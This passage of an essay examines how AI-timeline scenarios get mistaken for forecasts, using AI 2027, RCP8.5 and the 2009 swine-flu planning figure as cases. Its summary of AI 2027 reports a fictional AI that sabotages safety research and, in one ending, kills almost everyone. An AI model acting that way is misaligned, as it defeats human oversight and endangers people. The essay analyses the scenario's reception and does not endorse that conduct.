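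This would be worse than the cascade among the ten researchers, because that one started from two real pieces of evidence and this one can start from none. It also becomes easier to start as the leverage argument becomes more popular. As more people plan for early dates because of leverage, a plan becomes weaker evidence of what its author expects, but a listener who has never heard the argument will still treat the plan as a forecast.

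The newcomer can reasonably conclude from her colleagues' plans that they don't think 2028 is absurd, but not that they think it likely. Work on an early date can take half the decision weight at a credence of 20% if it has four times the leverage of work on later dates. At a credence of 2%, it would need 49 times the leverage.

All of this is conjecture about how listeners respond. No experiment has shown people a colleague's plans, with and without the leverage argument behind them, and measured how much their forecasts changed, although one would be easy to run. Some people do distinguish acting on a scenario from believing it. In an exchange on *Ingroup deference*, one participant granted that acting on improbable scenarios can lead a person to neglected opportunities, but asked whether that person wouldn't still want to get the probabilities right. The other rejected the idea that a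 view that takes everyone's opinion into account is right and an independent view is wrong, because people should very rarely use the first kind to make decisions. If people follow that advice, their choices will reflect their own reasoning more and what they would bet on less, so an observer who treats every choice as a bet will be wrong more often.

### Whether to have a view of one's own

Deference can still be reasonable. The third researcher in the line was right to copy, and so is a patient who believes her doctor. Another commenter on Clarke's post recalled hearing from more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who named other smart people and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. About a year later the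 prediction came true. The people who deferred to Hassabis were right, but it would have been a mistake to count them as a dozen independent sources.

In March 2026 a LessWrong contributor returned to the question in *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*. The writer had once reasoned that people like Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter and better informed, and had spent thousands more hours on the subject, so there was little chance of improving on their forecasts. But they disagree with each other, and the writer saw no principled way to choose between them. The writer had half-jokingly considered assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around the result.

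According to the post, the standard advice to think for oneself or defer to experts is too vague to follow. People who recommend thinking for oneself don't mean ignoring every existing forecast and learning machine learning from scratch. Metaculus, Yudkowsky and a typical professor who has thought about timelines for twenty minutes would all give different answers, so choosing which expert to defer to already takes judgement. The writer settled on "mindful deferring", which means studying the arguments long enough to know why the experts believe what they do.

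Two of the reasons offered for this hold even if the student never forecasts better than the expert. One is that a person who has only borrowed a date doesn't know what it depended on, so she cannot revise it when something happens. If she plans around 2028 on someone else's word, she will not recognise the news that should make her stop, and the option to switch plans, which was one of the arguments for working on early dates, will be of little use to her. The other reason is that surveys and prediction markets rely on people forecasting independently, and the average contains less information as more people take their forecast from it.

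Another exchange concerned superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, most of whom expect less from AI than the forum's regulars do. One contributor thought their views on AI should carry almost no weight, because they had repeatedly underestimated progress on tests of AI systems and few seemed to know the technical arguments. He wanted people to defer less in general and speak from their own understanding, because listeners would learn more that way, even if what they heard was less accurate on average.

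His critic agreed that the superforecasters' record should count against them but asked by how much, since a few specialists who had predicted test scores better had not shown they were right about everything else. The critic also doubted that independent thinking protects a community from groupthink. People's surroundings affect which counterarguments they look for and which evidence they notice, so a hundred people on the same forum can think for themselves and still make similar mistakes. The critic suggested arguing from one's own view but letting other people's views influence one's actions. This is workable, but someone whose visible plans partly reflect deference will pass other people's opinions on to anyone who takes those plans as evidence.

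### Stating a view before deferring

Ryan Greenblatt follows the first half of that suggestion. He usually states something close to his independent impression, to prevent "deference cascades". He is like the third researcher in the line of ten if she reports her own evidence even though the first two have made the opposite answer more probable. She will be wrong more often than if she deferred to them, but the people after her can learn something from her answer.

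If all ten researchers reported only their own evidence, and seven said early and three said late, a listener could double the odds of early seven times and halve them three times, reaching 16:1. Those odds are four times what she could get from the unanimous ten in the cascade, even though the field would look much more divided.

Greenblatt does not claim to separate the two views cleanly. His own opinions came out of conversations with a wide range of people, so the views he reports before deferring are already partly borrowed. He also thinks that deferring makes little practical difference in his case, and that it raises his probability for very early dates as well as for late ones. The practice helps listeners only if they know about it, because someone who assumes that his figures already include other experts' doubts will not adjust for those doubts herself.

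It matters more because Cotra listens to him. Clarke's respondents named her more often than anyone except themselves, and she has since written that she now defers heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to similar people at Redwood and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She explained that they understand the conceptual arguments as deeply as she does and have much more practical experience with the most capable systems. Clarke had asked for this kind of open deference, but it also means that a newcomer who consults both Cotra and Greenblatt is partly hearing one opinion twice. If Greenblatt had first moved his figures towards hers, Cotra would be getting some of her old view back from him and could mistake it for confirmation.

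## AI 2027: a scenario heard as a prediction

In April 2025 a new non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a story about how AI might transform the world within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI the year before because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He wrote the story with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record, and two other researchers, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The authors have since set out what they believed at the time, so we can compare their credences with what the public heard.

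### The story and its authors' medians

In the story, AI systems get better at programming during 2025 and 2026, and in early 2027 they take over coding at the leading AI company. China steals the company's model. The AI systems speed up research on their own successors, and by the end of 2027 they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. When people at the company see signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and builds an AI that does what its overseers want.

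In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors wrote two endings partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. They did not take this precaution with the date, which is the same in both endings.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) qualified their scenario in several ways. *AI 2027* called it their "best guess", and a footnote on the front page said their median dates were somewhat later than 2027. In a forum post announcing the story, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues described themselves as "highly uncertain". Alexander's own announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He summarised the plot as what the team thought would happen, then asked whether they really expected things to move so fast and answered "Sort of no".

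Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander wrote that he and the rest of the team had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. So none of the team thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

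### How 2027 got into the title

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the writing began in early 2024, as it had been since late 2022. The team finished a draft in December 2024 and spent the next few months revising it. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, partly because of an argument Lifland was developing with another forecaster. Lifland told AXRP that by then, moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. Alexander gave the same reason for keeping 2027 more bluntly, and added that Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year.

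Lifland says he went along with a date four years before his own median because the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, he thought 2027 was plausible enough, and he preferred giving one person the final say to designing the story by committee. He also gave some weight to telling people that things could change very soon, but he is not sure this affected his decision. In hindsight, he thinks it would have been reasonable to push for a date between their two medians.

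The story's 2027 date began as Kokotajlo's own belief. When his estimate moved later, he kept 2027 as a working premise for the draft but continued to give a later date when interviewers asked him.

The website also included technical forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast progress would be after that. Lifland says the team forecast computing power early and then, roughly speaking, wrote the story to illustrate the results. But the forecasts of dates came later, and mostly explained the team's reasoning about a timetable it had already chosen.

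The team chose the title by survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", echoing his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like", which had held up well. He had also argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but colleagues convinced him that the title should be short and contain the year. He now thinks that, of his top three choices, only the one without a year would have been better.

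Yudkowsky later wrote that when he saw the title, he shook his head at people giving up their credibility in 2027 for a short-term gain. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice before they had a title, and would probably have changed it if he had objected before publication. Another commenter doubted that the title mattered. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still expects it to remain a normal technology, people won't hold the title against the team, and if it hasn't, calling the story "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

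### Why a story without delays ends early

The median of a forecast is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. The median can be several years later than the mode, because many things can delay a technology by a long time, while few can bring it forward by as much.

Suppose AGI requires four steps, one after another. Each step has an 80% chance of finishing on time and is otherwise equally likely to finish one, two, three or four years late. If no step is late, AGI arrives in 2027.

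| Year of arrival | Chance of that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 41% | 41% |
| 2028 | 10% | 51% |
| 2029 | 11% | 62% |
| 2030 | 12% | 75% |
| After 2030 | 25% | 100% |

A writer who chooses the most likely result at each step will end her story in 2027, the year she considers most likely for AGI. But she thinks there is a 59% chance that AGI will arrive later, and her median is 2028. To end the story in 2028, she would have to make one step exactly a year late, and any particular delay is unlikely. One commenter compared this to a person who expects a project to take six months but can list only four months of work. The other two months are for problems the person expects but can't yet identify.

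Real forecasts for AGI on two popular prediction sites similarly peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031, according to *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a review posted within a week of the scenario.

Choosing the most likely event every time also leaves out surprises. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, so a story written this way will never include it. But the chance that it happens at least once in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63%. He thinks the team should perhaps have included more events of this kind, though critics could have pointed to each one as improbable.

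An illustrative scenario shows how events might fit together, so it does not have to end at the most likely date or the median. Its author can choose an early date because people are least prepared for it. Alexander suggested reading *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that things go at least that fast. This is consistent with his statement that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, since the most likely of many possible years can still be improbable.

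Some parts of the story were also much more speculative than others. The authors run a four-hour exercise in which groups of 8 to 14 people play governments and AI companies, starting from the story's April 2027. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes this as the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments might do extreme things after that. Lifland thought the particular goals the story gives its AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. As the conjunction rule implies, the whole story is far less likely than any of its parts, including the date.

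The exercise has been run more than 30 times, and its players have included congressional staff, journalists and AI company researchers. Carroll's students became more confident in an election result after briefly imagining it, so acting out 2027 for four hours might also affect what players expect. The organisers could test this by asking players before and after each game when they expect the scenario's events to happen.

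### What the press made of it

Some of the earliest coverage had already attributed a single timeline to all the authors. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), published on 4 April, reported that the authors expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence in the next two to three years. That was about right for Kokotajlo but too early for Lifland, whose median was six years away. An article on two Chinese news sites the same day went further, announcing in its headline a "doomsday timeline" in which superintelligent AI takes over the world in 2027.

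Coverage became less accurate when the authors gave later dates. They released a new forecasting model at the end of December 2025, and the Guardian reported it under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc's was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Inc's headline was wrong even about the story, where the deaths come in 2030 and in only one of the two endings.

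On 27 January 2026, Lifland and colleagues published a correction. They wrote that several articles implied they had been confident of 2027. Others compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so starting from 2027 added a year to the apparent delay. Some journalists also mistook dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's, although they were labelled as based on Lifland's assumptions.

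The authors accepted part of the blame for the second mistake, because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's dates first and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. They made these corrections almost ten months after publishing the story, and a reader who remembered only the title had no particular reason to look for them.

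Critics also concentrated on the date. One, who writes as titotal, had planned to ignore the project until its predictions failed, but examined the timeline model in detail because the story kept spreading. Lifland thinks titotal and another reader found real faults in the model, though he rejects titotal's view that such exercises have little value. He had wanted more discussion of the rest of the story. The team offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario, but Lifland found the submissions less exciting than he had hoped. He told AXRP that the title contributed to people's focus on dates, which was stronger than the team had expected.

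### What happens when the year passes

Ord thinks most people take a named year as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, though academics may hope they will take it as a median. So many people heard of *AI 2027*, and so many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction, that he expects some of them to treat its authors, or everyone who worries about AI, as discredited once 2027 has passed.

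The size of the loss depends on what people think AI 2027 predicted. Lifland said in the interview that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance by the end of 2027. An imaginary sceptic might give it 2%. If the year ends without AGI, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the sceptic 98%. A listener should then multiply the odds that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster by 80/98, which lowers them by less than a fifth. But a listener who believes he gave AGI a 90% chance will multiply them by 10/98, which cuts them almost tenfold. Nearly all of that loss would be due to the misunderstanding.

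Some people had already chosen such a test date. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 arrives and the world feels much as it did in 2025. A commenter objected that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would do little to test roughly 80% of the forecasts people had registered. Someone replied that they hadn't known this, because almost everything they heard was about AGI in the next few years. This person seems to have made the mistake described earlier of judging what people believe by what they talk about most.

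AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier. A reader who had seen only the January headlines would probably have assumed that the dates were still moving later.

### False alarms and trust

Research on weather warnings gives some idea of the harm false alarms can do. Tornado warnings are the best-studied case, because American forecasters issue a great many and most turn out to be false. In a 2009 analysis of tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that otherwise similar tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This suggests that people who have had more false alarms are slower to take shelter, although the records showed only casualties, not what people did or believed.

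Joseph Trainor and colleagues surveyed people in tornado-prone areas for a 2015 paper. They too found that people were less likely to protect themselves where false alarms were more common. But respondents' impressions of how often warnings were false did not track the actual rate, and respondents disagreed about what counts as a false alarm.

In an experiment Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn published the same year, participants repeatedly received advice on whether to treat a town's roads against ice, then made the decision themselves. They followed the advice less when it had often been wrong, but slightly reducing false alarms had little effect. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more reliably.

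These results partly support Ord's concern. False alarms seem to make people less responsive, but the effect is moderate, and people still heed a warning system that is wrong more often than it is right. The effect could be larger for AI forecasts because most people will hear only a few predictions with dates and may judge the whole subject by one of them, whereas a town gets many tornado warnings and can learn how reliable they are. It could also be smaller, because it may be harder to tell whether an AI forecast failed than whether a tornado came. If AI has transformed some industries by the end of 2027 without becoming superintelligent, people may disagree about whether the alarm was false, as the residents did about tornadoes.

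### When an early warning is worth the risk

A warning can be right to issue even if it will probably turn out to be false. Let p be the probability of the event, L the harm people avoid by heeding the warning if the event happens, C the cost of preparing, and T the harm done by lost trust if it doesn't happen. The warning is worth giving if

p × L > C + (1 − p) × T

In an invented example, p is 20%, L is 10 and C is 1. The left side is then 2 and the right side is 1 + 0.8T, so the warning is worthwhile if T is below 1.25, even though it has an 80% chance of proving false. If the speaker makes the 20% clear, T should be smaller, because an uneventful year will surprise fewer people.

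Defenders of *AI 2027* have made this argument explicitly. One commenter wrote that a leader in the field might think it prudent to warn people that a serious risk could arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance of that is less than 50%. Another said that people will accuse him of crying wolf if humanity survives, and that he was willing to accept the damage to his reputation.

A person can decide to risk her own reputation, but Ord worries that the public will also discount other people's warnings, including those of forecasters who always gave later dates. Trust would also be lower in exactly the futures where it is most needed. If AI transforms the world in 2027, "AI 2027" will have no credibility problem, but if the transformation comes in 2035, people who worry about AI risk will need governments to listen to them in the early 2030s. A planner who gives most of her attention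 to early scenarios is therefore likely to underestimate T.

A few months before *AI 2027* appeared, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum examined the charge of crying wolf about AI. It first considered the claim that people have always expected new technologies to end the world. It found that fears about trains and electricity concerned local dangers such as madness and electrocution. A few people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, but physicists agreed that it was safe. The essay found no such consensus about AI.

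She then looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and asked for examples on Twitter. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them probably sympathetic to her side, and nobody sent one that met her standard. She did find proposals to restrict AI systems no more powerful than some that were already in use and had done no great harm. She thought these proposals contributed to the impression of false alarms, but pointed out that proposing to guard against a danger is different from predicting that it will happen. She concluded that the movement had not cried wolf so far, but that it would be fair to say it had if no AI capable of disempowering humanity emerged within ten years.

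*AI 2027* gave critics a date much sooner than that. She had advised emphasising uncertainty and, more tentatively, spending less effort on forecasting dates and more on plans that would work if AI came soon. The second suggestion would protect a movement from failed predictions, but it could make belief drift harder to detect, because people would still be planning for an early date while stating fewer probabilities that showed what they believed.

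One reader thought her first piece of advice would fail, because politicians rarely act urgently on hedged messages. Elmore of PauseAI US also wants an urgent political response, but she thinks dates are a poor way to get one because they create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence of danger. Someone replied that careful forecasts had drawn governments' attention to AI, and that specific claims can help people who vaguely feel that disaster is inevitable and nothing can be done. The reception of *AI 2027* fits both accounts. The story reached far more people than its authors expected, and many of them argued about the year.

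### Whether anyone's belief drifted

The order of events mostly doesn't fit the idea that AI 2027's authors came to believe the scenario by working on it. Kokotajlo had held a median of 2027 for about a year before he began the story. He then spent more than a year working out what would happen in each month of 2027. If acting on the scenario had steadily raised his credence in it, he should have become surer of that year, but his median moved later. Other evidence could have hidden a small effect. Lifland's case is less clear because his median did move earlier while he worked on the project.

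Deliberate emphasis only partly explains the choice of year. When asked whether the date was set frighteningly early to make people feel the danger, Kokotajlo answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. Lifland wanted to tell people how soon things could change, which is closer to emphasis, but he doubts that this was decisive.

AI 2027 laid out a scenario that unfolds earlier than its stated median forecast. The scenario became a prediction mainly on its way to the audience, as some journalists reported it as a prediction that AI would take over or kill everyone in 2027. If a reader then considers 2027 more likely because she thinks experts are confident of it, that is belief drift, since she has learned nothing about AI.

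No one knows how many people did this, because headlines and website visits don't measure what readers came to believe. Lifland thinks many readers rightly concluded that AGI could come quickly. If the story's arguments persuaded them, they were responding to reasons, even if they also remembered the wrong year. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving some people the full text and others only the title and a headline, then asking both groups when they expect AGI and when they think the authors expect it.

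## Planning scenarios taken for forecasts in climate research and pandemic planning

*AI 2027* came to be read as a prediction mainly in the press. Climate researchers have argued for years about RCP8.5, a scenario that banks, planners and some scientists treated as the likely future, although its developers had warned against reading it as a forecast. The British government had a similar problem in 2009 with a figure for how many deaths the health service should prepare for in an influenza pandemic. Both cases are documented more extensively than any in AI safety, but the documents mostly record how people used and described the scenarios, and give only indirect evidence of how likely people thought they were.

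### What RCP8.5 was for

Climate models calculate how the atmosphere, oceans and ice respond to greenhouse gases, but not how much gas people will emit. Modelling groups around the world therefore run the same few emissions scenarios and compare the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). For its fifth round, researchers selected four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), ranging from RCP2.6, the lowest, to RCP8.5, the highest. The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, roughly the extra energy that human activity adds to the climate system, in watts per square metre.

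*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers reviewed 324 published scenarios and chose a small set of pathways to cover the whole range, with little regard for likelihood. The pathways had to lie about 2 watts per square metre apart so that climate models would give distinguishable results, and the researchers wanted an even number to avoid a clear middle one. They wrote that nobody should interpret the pathways as forecasts and that they attached no likelihood to any of them.

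In *RCP 8.5*, Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) describe the scenario they built for the highest pathway. The population reaches 12 billion by 2100, incomes grow slowly, clean technology improves slowly, and governments adopt no policies to limit climate change. Energy demand almost triples and coal use rises almost tenfold. They say the scenario's main purpose was to provide input for the climate models.

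### Why modellers wanted a high scenario

Simulating strong warming makes the human effect on climate easier to distinguish from natural variation. Suppose a region's rainfall drops by 2% for each degree of warming, while natural variation can move the average by 5% either way. The effect of one degree would be hard to detect, but the 10% drop at five degrees would stand out, and modellers could divide it by five to estimate the effect per degree. This works whether or not five degrees of warming is likely.

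The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) gives other examples in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*. The most recent report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, described the world at 3°C and 4°C of warming by averaging the models that warmed that much. Enough models did so only under SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Ice-sheet modelers also used RCP8.5, and found that even with that much forcing, none of their models melted Greenland's ice as fast as it was actually melting. If a model responds too weakly, an exaggerated input may produce a more realistic result.

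Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, add that RCP8.5 resembled the high scenarios of earlier IPCC reports, so scientists could compare results across decades. They are the scenario's best-known critics, but they accept that such choices might be justifiable if people used climate models only to test scientific ideas. A modeller who runs RCP8.5 for these reasons accepts it as a premise in Bratman's sense and needs no view about how much coal people will burn in 2090.

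### How it became "business as usual"

The makers of RCP8.5 called it a baseline, meaning a scenario without climate policy. Riahi and colleagues also described it as "a relatively conservative business as usual case". Riahi also co-wrote the warning against reading the pathways as forecasts, which appeared in the same special issue of a journal. The description is compatible with the warning if "business as usual" means only that governments do nothing about the climate. But the phrase ordinarily means that things will carry on as they are, and a reader who understood it that way would take RCP8.5 for the future the world was heading towards.

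Even a reader who understood the condition could have gone wrong, because other baselines were possible. The 2011 overview by van Vuuren and colleagues described RCP6 as a possible medium baseline, and put RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile of published baseline scenarios, so only about one in ten went higher. That is a share of published papers, not a probability. But suppose, for illustration, that it were one, that governments had a 40% chance of adopting no climate policy, and that emissions could not get this high if they did adopt one. The chance of emissions as high as RCP8.5 or higher would then be

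0.4 × 0.1 = 4%

A person who dropped both conditions would be treating a 4% possibility as the expected outcome.

The IPCC had tried to avoid this kind of confusion. Its first report, in 1990, had a business-as-usual scenario, but the set of scenarios it published in 2000 had none, and the IPCC declined to say which of them were likelier. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that policy analysts needed probabilities and would otherwise have to work out their own. According to Pielke and Ritchie, the IPCC later singled out RCP8.5 as its only business-as-usual scenario. Hausfather (2019) noted in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that RCP8.5 was "frequently referred to" as business as usual. Schneider seems to have been right that readers would assign their own probabilities if they were given none, and the business-as-usual label made it easy to assign RCP8.5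 a high one.

Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar and found almost 7,200 papers that used RCP8.5 between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021, or more than 90 a week. Nearly 1,500 used SSP5-8.5. These totals include papers that used the scenarios for the good reasons above, so they can't show how many authors called RCP8.5 business as usual, let alone how many believed it. Schmidt thinks it is lazy to measure the field's integrity by counting mentions of the scenario. The counts do show how often a reader of climate research would have come across it, and repetition alone could have made it seem more credible.

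In an earlier working paper, *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, Pielke and Ritchie (2020) partly blamed the misuse on the number of disciplines that had to share the scenarios. One set had to serve both users who wanted to explore extremes and users who wanted to compare policies. An economist estimating the cost of doing nothing needs a realistic baseline, and the highest pathway was the one labeled "business as usual".

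### The dispute over plausibility

In *Emissions*, published in *Nature* in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked their colleagues to stop treating the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome. They thought the world it described was becoming less plausible every year and that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Pielke and Ritchie made a harsher charge the following year, when they called the misuse of climate scenarios one of the century's most significant failures of scientific integrity.

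Much of the case against RCP8.5 concerns coal. Pielke and Ritchie point out that in the scenario, coal use per person grows sixfold by 2100, whereas the International Energy Agency and other forecasters thought global coal use had already peaked or soon would. Pielke and Ritchie found the same reliance on coal in the other baselines. In their view, all the baselines had become unrealistic, RCP8.5 most of all.

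In *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the scenario by comparing its total carbon dioxide emissions with the total people had actually emitted. This is a sensible comparison because the forcing in 2100 depends closely on how much carbon dioxide people emit over the whole century. They found that the two totals were within 1% of each other and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to the middle of the century. They concluded that it was still useful for judging physical risks over the next few decades.

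The running total of emissions also diverges slowly after two paths separate. Suppose that two scenarios share the same history, with 500 billion tonnes emitted by 2020 and 40 billion tonnes emitted in that year. In one, annual emissions stay at 40 billion. In the other, they rise steadily to 80 billion in 2050. By 2030 annual emissions are a third higher in the second scenario, but its running total is only about 7% higher. A close match between past totals is therefore weak evidence for either path, since both would have produced it. The set of scenarios that followed the RCPs weakens the defence further because, by Schwalm and colleagues' own method, two of its medium scenarios match near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5 does.

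Some of the disagreement disappears once the date is specified. A scenario can be good enough for estimating flood risk in 2040 but a poor guide to 2100, by which time most of its extra coal would have been burnt. Other replies defended the "business-as-usual" label. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt answered that the developers and the IPCC had been explicit about the scenarios' limits, and that people had long described RCP8.5 as a business-as-usual pathway with a continued emphasis on fossil fuels. The second point is true, but it is a weak defence because the critics were objecting to that very description.

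### Who came to believe it

Climate modellers show the least sign of having changed their minds. Schmidt says they responded to the dispute with a "collective shrug", because a climate model's results depend on emissions and not on the story behind them. He is defending his own field, but his account fits how modellers used the scenario.

Schmidt concedes that banks and consultants, who are further from the models, used the projections from CMIP's sixth round "as if they were real predictions", and that people who plan for the effects of climate change often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely outcome. His concession is better evidence than the same claim from a critic, because he was defending the scenarios at the time. Pielke and Ritchie describe companies that turned implausible scenarios into predictions and sold them to governments and businesses. They also think that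 press releases, news coverage and campaigners passed extreme results on to the public without their caveats.

None of this involved asking people how likely they thought RCP8.5 was before and after they worked with it. A bank may test its loans against the scenario only to learn whether it would survive. People who did take it for the likely future may never have had another view. If so, they were more like the newcomer who sees three senior colleagues planning for 2028 and concludes that the colleagues expect it than like the debaters, who talked themselves into their assigned sides. The label "business as usual" and the thousands of papers gave them a false impression of what the experts thought.

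Some of the emphasis may also have been deliberate. Pielke and Ritchie, citing a 2012 review, report that when the IPCC declined to say which of its 2000 scenarios were likely, some environmental groups objected that this made it look as though emissions might fall modestly without any climate policy. They take this as a sign that people use scenarios to motivate action as well as to picture the future. An advocate who wants to motivate action has a reason to prefer a high baseline, whatever she believes.

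### The scenarios of 2026

In April 2026 the researchers who design CMIP's scenarios published a new set for the seventh round. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The new High scenario assumes that governments undo their current policies, and its emissions are meant to be "as high as plausible". A Medium scenario assumes that policies stay as they were in 2025.

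The Medium scenario probably does more to prevent the old mistake than the lower ceiling does, because analysts who want to know where current policies lead no longer have to use an extreme case. The designers still give no probabilities. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, admit that this is a subjective judgement, and expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. Some researchers have produced probabilistic forecasts of emissions, but the designers say these depend on choices that the field does not widely share. Schneider's objection therefore still partly applies, although users now have a better idea of which scenarios are the extremes.

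A lower ceiling on emissions doesn't rule out severe warming. The preliminary estimates for 2100 run from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C, but the climate could react more strongly than the central estimates assume, and warming could still exceed 4°C by then, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer*. In *The worst case climate scenario is gone*, Harvey (2026) reports that scientists also dropped the best-case scenario, and quotes van Vuuren as saying that the world is in a much worse situation than it was 15 years ago.

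Much of the public reaction left this out. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, describes a post in which President Trump announced that a United Nations climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Schmidt replies that every round of CMIP gets new scenarios and that researchers had planned this update for years. He is right about the procedure, but people who had heard RCP8.5 called "business as usual" had some reason to see its withdrawal as a failed forecast, just as people who remembered only the title of *AI 2027* saw later dates as a retreat.

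The correction was also slow. Critics had published their doubts about the coal assumptions by 2017, the *Nature* article followed in 2020, and the replacement came 15 years after the papers that introduced RCP8.5. Schmidt blames the process for updating the pathways, which takes about a decade, and thinks funders could make annual updates possible. In the meantime, anyone who wanted results from the full range of climate models had to use the old scenarios, even if they no longer found them plausible.

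### The reasonable worst case of 2009

British officials corrected their planning figure much faster. In July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, the government published a "reasonable worst case" for the health service to prepare for. Up to 30% of the population might fall ill, and up to 0.35% of those people might die. For about 62 million people, that gives

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000 deaths

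The government presented this as a planning figure, not a prediction, but newspapers put the 65,000 in their headlines. As evidence came in that the illness was usually mild, officials cut the worst case to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October. Dame Deirdre Hine's independent review of the response, published in July 2010, reported 457 deaths in the United Kingdom, and the worst case of 65,000 was more than 140 times that number.

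That ratio does not show that the figure was a mistake, because a worst case is supposed to be higher than the actual outcome nearly every time. Hine judged the response proportionate and effective overall, but found that in the early weeks ministers and officials had expected more from mathematical models than the scarce data could support. Newspaper readers were more likely than officials to have come to believe that 65,000 people would die, since the officials lowered their own figure twice in about three months.

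Planning around one scenario also did a different, longer-term harm. In July 2024 the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning had concentrated on influenza. The Inquiry criticised the reliance on a single scenario and recommended that governments assess a wider range, rather than one reasonable worst case for each risk. Officials could have made this mistake without overestimating the chance of an influenza pandemic. When plans, exercises and stockpiles all start from one scenario, people have little occasion to ask what they would do in another. A team that plans only for AI in 2028 runs the same risk, even if every member still gives that date a 20% chance.

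### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Climate modellers wanted a strong signal and a wide range. British officials planned for a high number of deaths because running short of hospital beds is worse than having some to spare. Bratman's house owner reasoned the same way about his bills. Neither group chose its scenario because work would do more good if the scenario came true, so these cases show that people can mistake a planning scenario for a forecast, but they are not direct evidence about scenarios chosen for their leverage.

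Observations also did much to correct the mistake of reading scenarios as forecasts. Health officials could count deaths every week. Climate scenarios take longer to tell apart by their emissions, but researchers measure emissions every year, and Pielke and two colleagues (2022) could test hundreds of scenarios by how fast emissions from fossil fuels and industry grow in them. The full automation of AI research will happen once or not at all. Forecasters can check partial signs of it, such as how much research AI systems already do, but they disagree about what those signs imply about when it would happen.

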